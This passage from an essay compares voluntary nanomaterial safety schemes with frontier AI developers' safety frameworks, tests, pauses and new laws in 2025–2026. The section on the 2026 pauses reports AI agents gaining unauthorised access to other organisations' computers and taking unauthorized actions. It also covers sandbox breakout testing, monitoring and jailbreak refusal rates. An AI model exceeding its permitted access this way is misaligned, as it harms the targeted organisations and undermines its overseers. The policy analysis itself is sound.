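| Number of companies | Hundreds, many of them unknown to the regulator | A few dozen at most, nearly all well known | Helps |
| Money | Many small firms without a laboratory | Billions of dollars of investment | Helps |
| Public attention | Occasional | Constant | Helps |
| Testing skills | Often absent | In-house teams | Helps |
| Competition | Mostly in separate niches | Direct, with frequent releases | Hurts |
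| Speed of change | A recipe could last for years | New systems within months | Hurts |
| Who designs the tests | Mostly public bodies, slowly | Largely the developers | Hurts |
| Effect of one absentee | Mostly on its own workers, customers and surroundings | Possibly on everyone, if its system is dangerous and widely available | Hurts |

Free riding is less of a problem among leading AI developers because there are so few of them. When one of the five releases a system without a safety report, journalists and rival companies point it out within days, whereas few people outside the industry would notice if one of 20 nanotube makers stayed silent. Governments therefore don't have to publish a list of the companies that fail to take part, which Hansen had suggested Defra do.

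Cost is less of a barrier to taking part than it may seem, because a frontier AI developer can clearly afford tests the size of EPA's In-Depth projects. EPA had assumed that each project would take 2,500 hours, which comes to $500,000 at an invented rate of $200 an hour. According to Marchant and colleagues, Microsoft had invested an estimated $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024, which is 26,000 times as much.

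The larger cost may be delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new system will earn $10 million a day until a competitor matches it, and that outside testers need two weeks. If their work costs $5 million and the competitor's schedule does not change, the developer loses

14 × $10 million + $5 million = $145 million,

and the testers' bill is only about 3% of that. Delay would have mattered much less to a company with a light stabiliser that it expected to sell for years. Two former members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Jan Leike, who left the company that year, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". All three had fallen out with the management, but they had also seen it from the inside.

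Developers know their systems best and can test them long before outsiders get access. But a company that chooses the test, runs it and decides what counts as a pass can bias the result at each step, even if everyone involved is honest. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups develop together. Such standards could take the choice of test and the definition of a pass away from the developer. Mueller and Yoo admit that industry can capture the process and that standards may come too early. They expect private bodies to move faster than governments, which AI standards would require. The OECD took 13 years to produce its method for measuring how nanomaterials dissolve, and an AI test designed at the start of that period would have been useless by the end.

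The last row of the table shows a limit on what a high participation rate can achieve. If five of eight developers block requests for help with a biological weapon, someone who wants that help can go to the other three. How much this 63% participation reduces the danger depends on how capable the other three systems are. It may remove most of the danger while they are too weak to help, but very little once they catch up. Marchant made the general point that the "good guys" comply with soft law while the "bad guys" do not. This is adverse selection again, but its consequences are worse in AI because the developers that stay out can undo part of what the participants achieve.

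### Whether high participation refutes the precedent

Low participation only partly explains why the nanomaterial schemes failed. Even the companies that joined EPA's program sent very little toxicity data, so three times as many participants might have left the same gap. This weakens the argument that the precedent does not apply to AI because AI developers, unlike nanomaterial companies, have taken part.

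The incentive explanation also predicts that AI developers will sign. The invented company in the earlier example gained 10 (in thousands of pounds) from reporting, but its costs and expected losses brought the sum to −8, so it stayed away. Now suppose that it only has to sign a statement of principles. The benefit is still 10, preparation costs 1, and the statement reveals neither secrets nor hazards:

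10 − 1 − 0 − 0 = +9.

A company that refuses to report will still readily sign a commitment that requires little of it. High participation in such commitments is therefore to be expected if nanomaterial companies and AI developers respond to incentives in the same way. It does refute a cruder reading of the precedent, that companies ignore all voluntary schemes for uncertain technologies.

Biotechnology offers a more encouraging comparison. Since the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration has invited developers of genetically modified foods to submit safety data before they sell a new product. In 2001 the agency proposed making this compulsory, but it never finished the rule. According to Marchant and colleagues, every company that has brought such a food to market has still gone through the consultation. They cite two legal scholars who called the process "voluntary in name, but virtually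 compelled in fact", and they think companies comply because they would lose the trust of regulators and the public if they skipped it.

Full participation in a voluntary scheme is thus possible even when companies must hand over safety data. Like AI developers, the food developers were few, visible and dependent on public acceptance. But their regulator had long experience of food safety and real power over their products, and it told them what data it wanted. AI developers have faced strong public attention without an equivalent regulator. The comparison suggests that the structure of the AI industry makes a demanding voluntary scheme feasible, but a government would still have to ask for one.

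### Signing a framework and opening up to outside tests

EPA's two programs help separate participation that requires little of a company from participation that requires a lot. Signing the Seoul commitments required less than joining the Basic Program, because a signatory promised to write a policy, while a Basic participant had to describe actual materials, uses and exposures. Publishing a framework and a system card for each release is closer to Basic participation, and it provides more evidence about hazards than most Basic submissions did.

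The nearest equivalent of the In-Depth Program in AI is letting outsiders run new tests. In 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested new systems from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The four companies in the In-Depth Program had not begun any tests a year after its launch, so the AI developers did better here too. They may also have had more to gain. In return for access, a developer gets help from government specialists who know things about weapons that a private company cannot easily learn, while EPA had little to teach a nanotube maker about its own product.

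Only some developers have gone this far, and they have kept a good deal of control. In a voluntary arrangement, the company can decide which version of the system the testers see, how long they have and whether they can switch off the safeguards. The institutes noted that they had limited time and resources. The In-Depth Program's joint test plans would have given EPA more say over which questions the tests addressed, but no project got far enough to show whether this would have worked.

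The comparison with EPA's two programs fails in three places. Companies sent Basic submissions to a regulator, which could compare them and ask for more, whereas developers address their frameworks to the public, and nobody in particular has to reply. A framework also includes a promise to act on bad results, which neither program asked for. Finally, the results of an In-Depth project would have stayed useful for as long as anyone made the material, but a developer that opens one AI system to outside testers must decide again whether to do so a few months later, when it has a new system to sell and perhaps a closer competitor.

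## Whether voluntary AI commitments hold when the tests cannot decide

If the test for a capability threshold is inconclusive, a developer can act as though the system has or hasn't crossed it without clearly breaking the promise in its safety framework. BASF had similar freedom under its promise to sell only products it could guarantee were safe.

### How a test result becomes a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A system that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A system that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

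The decision has several steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score, set in advance, that indicates a system may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.
3. The group decides whether the system has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.
4. If the system has crossed it, the group assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
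5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

The scores alone do not settle the third step, because the group uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. This is sensible, since a test can be badly designed. OpenAI also treats any single measurement as a lower limit on a system's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. But outsiders can't tell from the scores what the company will decide.

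The thresholds are also vague. A system counts as High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI does not put a number on "meaningful", so two experts could agree on what a system can do but disagree on whether it has reached the threshold.

### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is the most direct public test of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI systems' safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks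 in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

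Other measures favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference just missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the team pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

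A developer could accurately quote the main measure to argue that its system was safe, and a critic could just as accurately quote the pooled estimate to argue that it was not. If "meaningful" help meant tripling a novice's chance of success, the trial would be fairly good evidence that these systems did not provide it, but if it meant raising that chance by half, the interval would include values both above and below the threshold.

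The trial was inconclusive partly because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

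A larger trial would probably also take longer, and time was already a problem. This trial, which came closest to testing the question in OpenAI's threshold, took eight months from start to publication. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the last session in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems and more practised users might do better. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

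### Treating an uncertain system as dangerous

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks with software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability anyway. An OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. These included refusing dangerous requests and having experts review suspicious ones. In *GPT-5*, OpenAI gives the same reasoning for its next major model. Anthropic had already applied stricter safeguards to some of its models in May 2025.

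NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from an American security organisation, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical. It pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether its High security controls were in place, and that outsiders would have had practically no way to disprove a claim that they were. Both comments are fair, because anyone could see that OpenAI had classified the system cautiously, but the value of that decision depended on safeguards that outsiders could only partly see.

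The precaution also put a fairly small burden on OpenAI, because it had the safeguards ready and could release the product with them. A small probability of serious harm is enough to justify a filter, just as it would have been enough to justify a compulsory questionnaire for nanomaterial companies, but stopping development is far more burdensome.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level at which a system can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber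 capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

The 2025 framework seemed to call for a full halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models, its most dangerous category, but OpenAI continued the work that met its new controls. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had just specified the safeguards and had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. But the framework had also said that OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still planning the revision on 18 August. By then, OpenAI already had a model that might be Critical.

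In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once:

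1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

OpenAI has other layers of defence, including automated filters and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, so the real chance of success should be lower. But nobody has agreed how low it must be. The tests had settled the question of Astra's capability, and OpenAI then had to make a similar judgement about its safeguards.

### Anthropic's looser promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company responded to uncertainty by dropping that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

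One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced the change was that tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had also supported a laboratory trial, which it did not name, and found the results ambiguous too. Without a clear result, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

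Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but they had put more emphasis on competitiveness and growth. It also said that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, and cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of protection for model weights was "currently not possible".

Competition was also part of the argument. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

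The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals, which it will grade itself on, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but none of Anthropic's models required such a review when the policy came out.

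In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to the post, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes but was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

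Ambiguous tests are a weak argument for the new policy, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well adopt a stricter default. The argument about competitors is stronger. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the danger might remain while Anthropic lost its influence over the industry. Nanomaterial companies faced the same free-rider problem, which a promise by one company cannot solve. However, the old pledge was supposed to matter most when it was hard to keep, and Anthropic removed it before being forced to choose whether to honor it.

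OpenAI's framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Frequent revisions let a company correct mistakes and respond to new evidence, but they also make the policy hard for outsiders to rely on, because the company may change the relevant rule before a difficult case arises.

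### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI systems from several developers gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, and another that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work.

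| Developer | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the July incident, with a case-by-case return |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
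| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Until about the end of August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still closed at the end of August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after another incident in September | Until 1 October |

The pauses were partial but costly. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the security work was very expensive and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the systems being monitored. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of Anthropic's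 reinforcement learning had resumed by then.

Companies made most of these pauses because their systems had already done something they were not supposed to do, not because of a capability threshold. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect such serious misbehaviour, and described the field as "unsettled science". The tests gave no warning in these cases, unlike the earlier inconclusive tests, which had left developers unsure whether a system was dangerous.

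Outsiders also had little say in when the pauses ended. After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. A day earlier, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

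### Whether the pauses show restraint or pressure

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can restrain itself without a legal duty, and that voluntary commitments can affect its behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, yet both gave up time that their rivals could use. OpenAI slowed Astra because of test results, not because Astra had harmed anyone. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily.

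But most of the pauses came after AI systems had entered other organisations' computers, and all of them took place under close public attention. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on an American congressman's website, describes widespread concern after the incidents and growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Nothing like this happened during the nanomaterial schemes. AI developers in 2026 had good reason to fear a law if they did nothing, so they may have paused because of that threat.

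Separating the two explanations would require a pause that meant a large sacrifice for the company and began before any publicity. The July 2025 decision on ChatGPT agent did not follow an incident of this kind, but the launch went ahead. The 2026 pauses did require large sacrifices, but politicians and journalists were already watching. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that developers will take precautions on uncertain evidence when the sacrifice is small, and will make larger sacrifices under pressure. Developers may also have paused in private, but outsiders cannot give them credit for that.

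The developers doubt they can go much further alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its announcement to repeat its call for the whole industry to pace its work. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had earlier suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

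### What the new laws require

New laws provide some of that help, although most are stronger on disclosure than on safety. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents, and publish their reasons for any important change to the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework, and Illinois has adopted its own law.

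California can therefore enforce a developer's commitments, but the developer still decides what to commit to. If it replaces a firm commitment with an aspiration, it has to explain the change but need not reverse it. A breach is also hard to prove when the framework leaves the decision to the developer's judgement and the test result is ambiguous.

The European Union goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models adequately against theft and report serious incidents under its AI Act. The duties to reduce risks and protect models go beyond disclosure because they concern whether the safeguards are good enough. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including with fines, since August 2026.

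A legal duty of this kind changes who decides, because officials can disagree with a company that judges its own safeguards sufficient. It does not make the evidence clearer. An official who read the biology trial would have the same estimate of 1.42 and the same wide interval as the developer. The law could still help by setting who has to prove what. An inconclusive trial would count against a developer that had to show its system was below a threshold, but would let the developer carry on if the regulator had to show the system was above it.

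Developers have begun to write separate documents for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match the legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its overall approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy. Separating the documents makes it easier to see what the law requires, but a promise that appears only in the voluntary one may be easier to withdraw.

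### The White House accord

The American federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, he and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

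Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator are both to check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards.

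An auditor could find out much that outsiders cannot, such as whether a company's monitoring catches a model that misbehaves. But without a common standard, the auditor cannot easily say how much risk is acceptable. The CENARIOS certificate for nanomaterial companies had a similar limit. AI companies also choose their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

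On 3 December, officials met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by the January date. These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary commitments, if the companies disclose whether they meet them. EPA had also set a target date, which many participants missed.

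### How long it took to get from promises to law

EPA's reporting rule came nine years after the Stewardship Program began, but California passed its law only two years after Anthropic published its first policy. The European Commission received its enforcement powers within three years of that policy, and New York's law will take effect a little more than three years after it. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules, so the stepping-stone argument has better support in AI than it had for nanomaterials.

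The comparison makes AI look better than it should in some respects. EPA's rule applied nationwide, whereas California's and New York's are state laws. More than three years after Anthropic's first policy, the federal government's response to the incidents of 2026 was another voluntary agreement. The Commission also proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these frameworks existed, so the European law did not simply grow out of company promises.

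EPA's rule required no new tests. California's law has a comparable limit, because it does not set the level of safety that a framework must achieve.

AI also changes a lot in two or three years. Anthropic says that large language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy, but that by February 2026 they could write and run code, use computers and carry out multi-step tasks.
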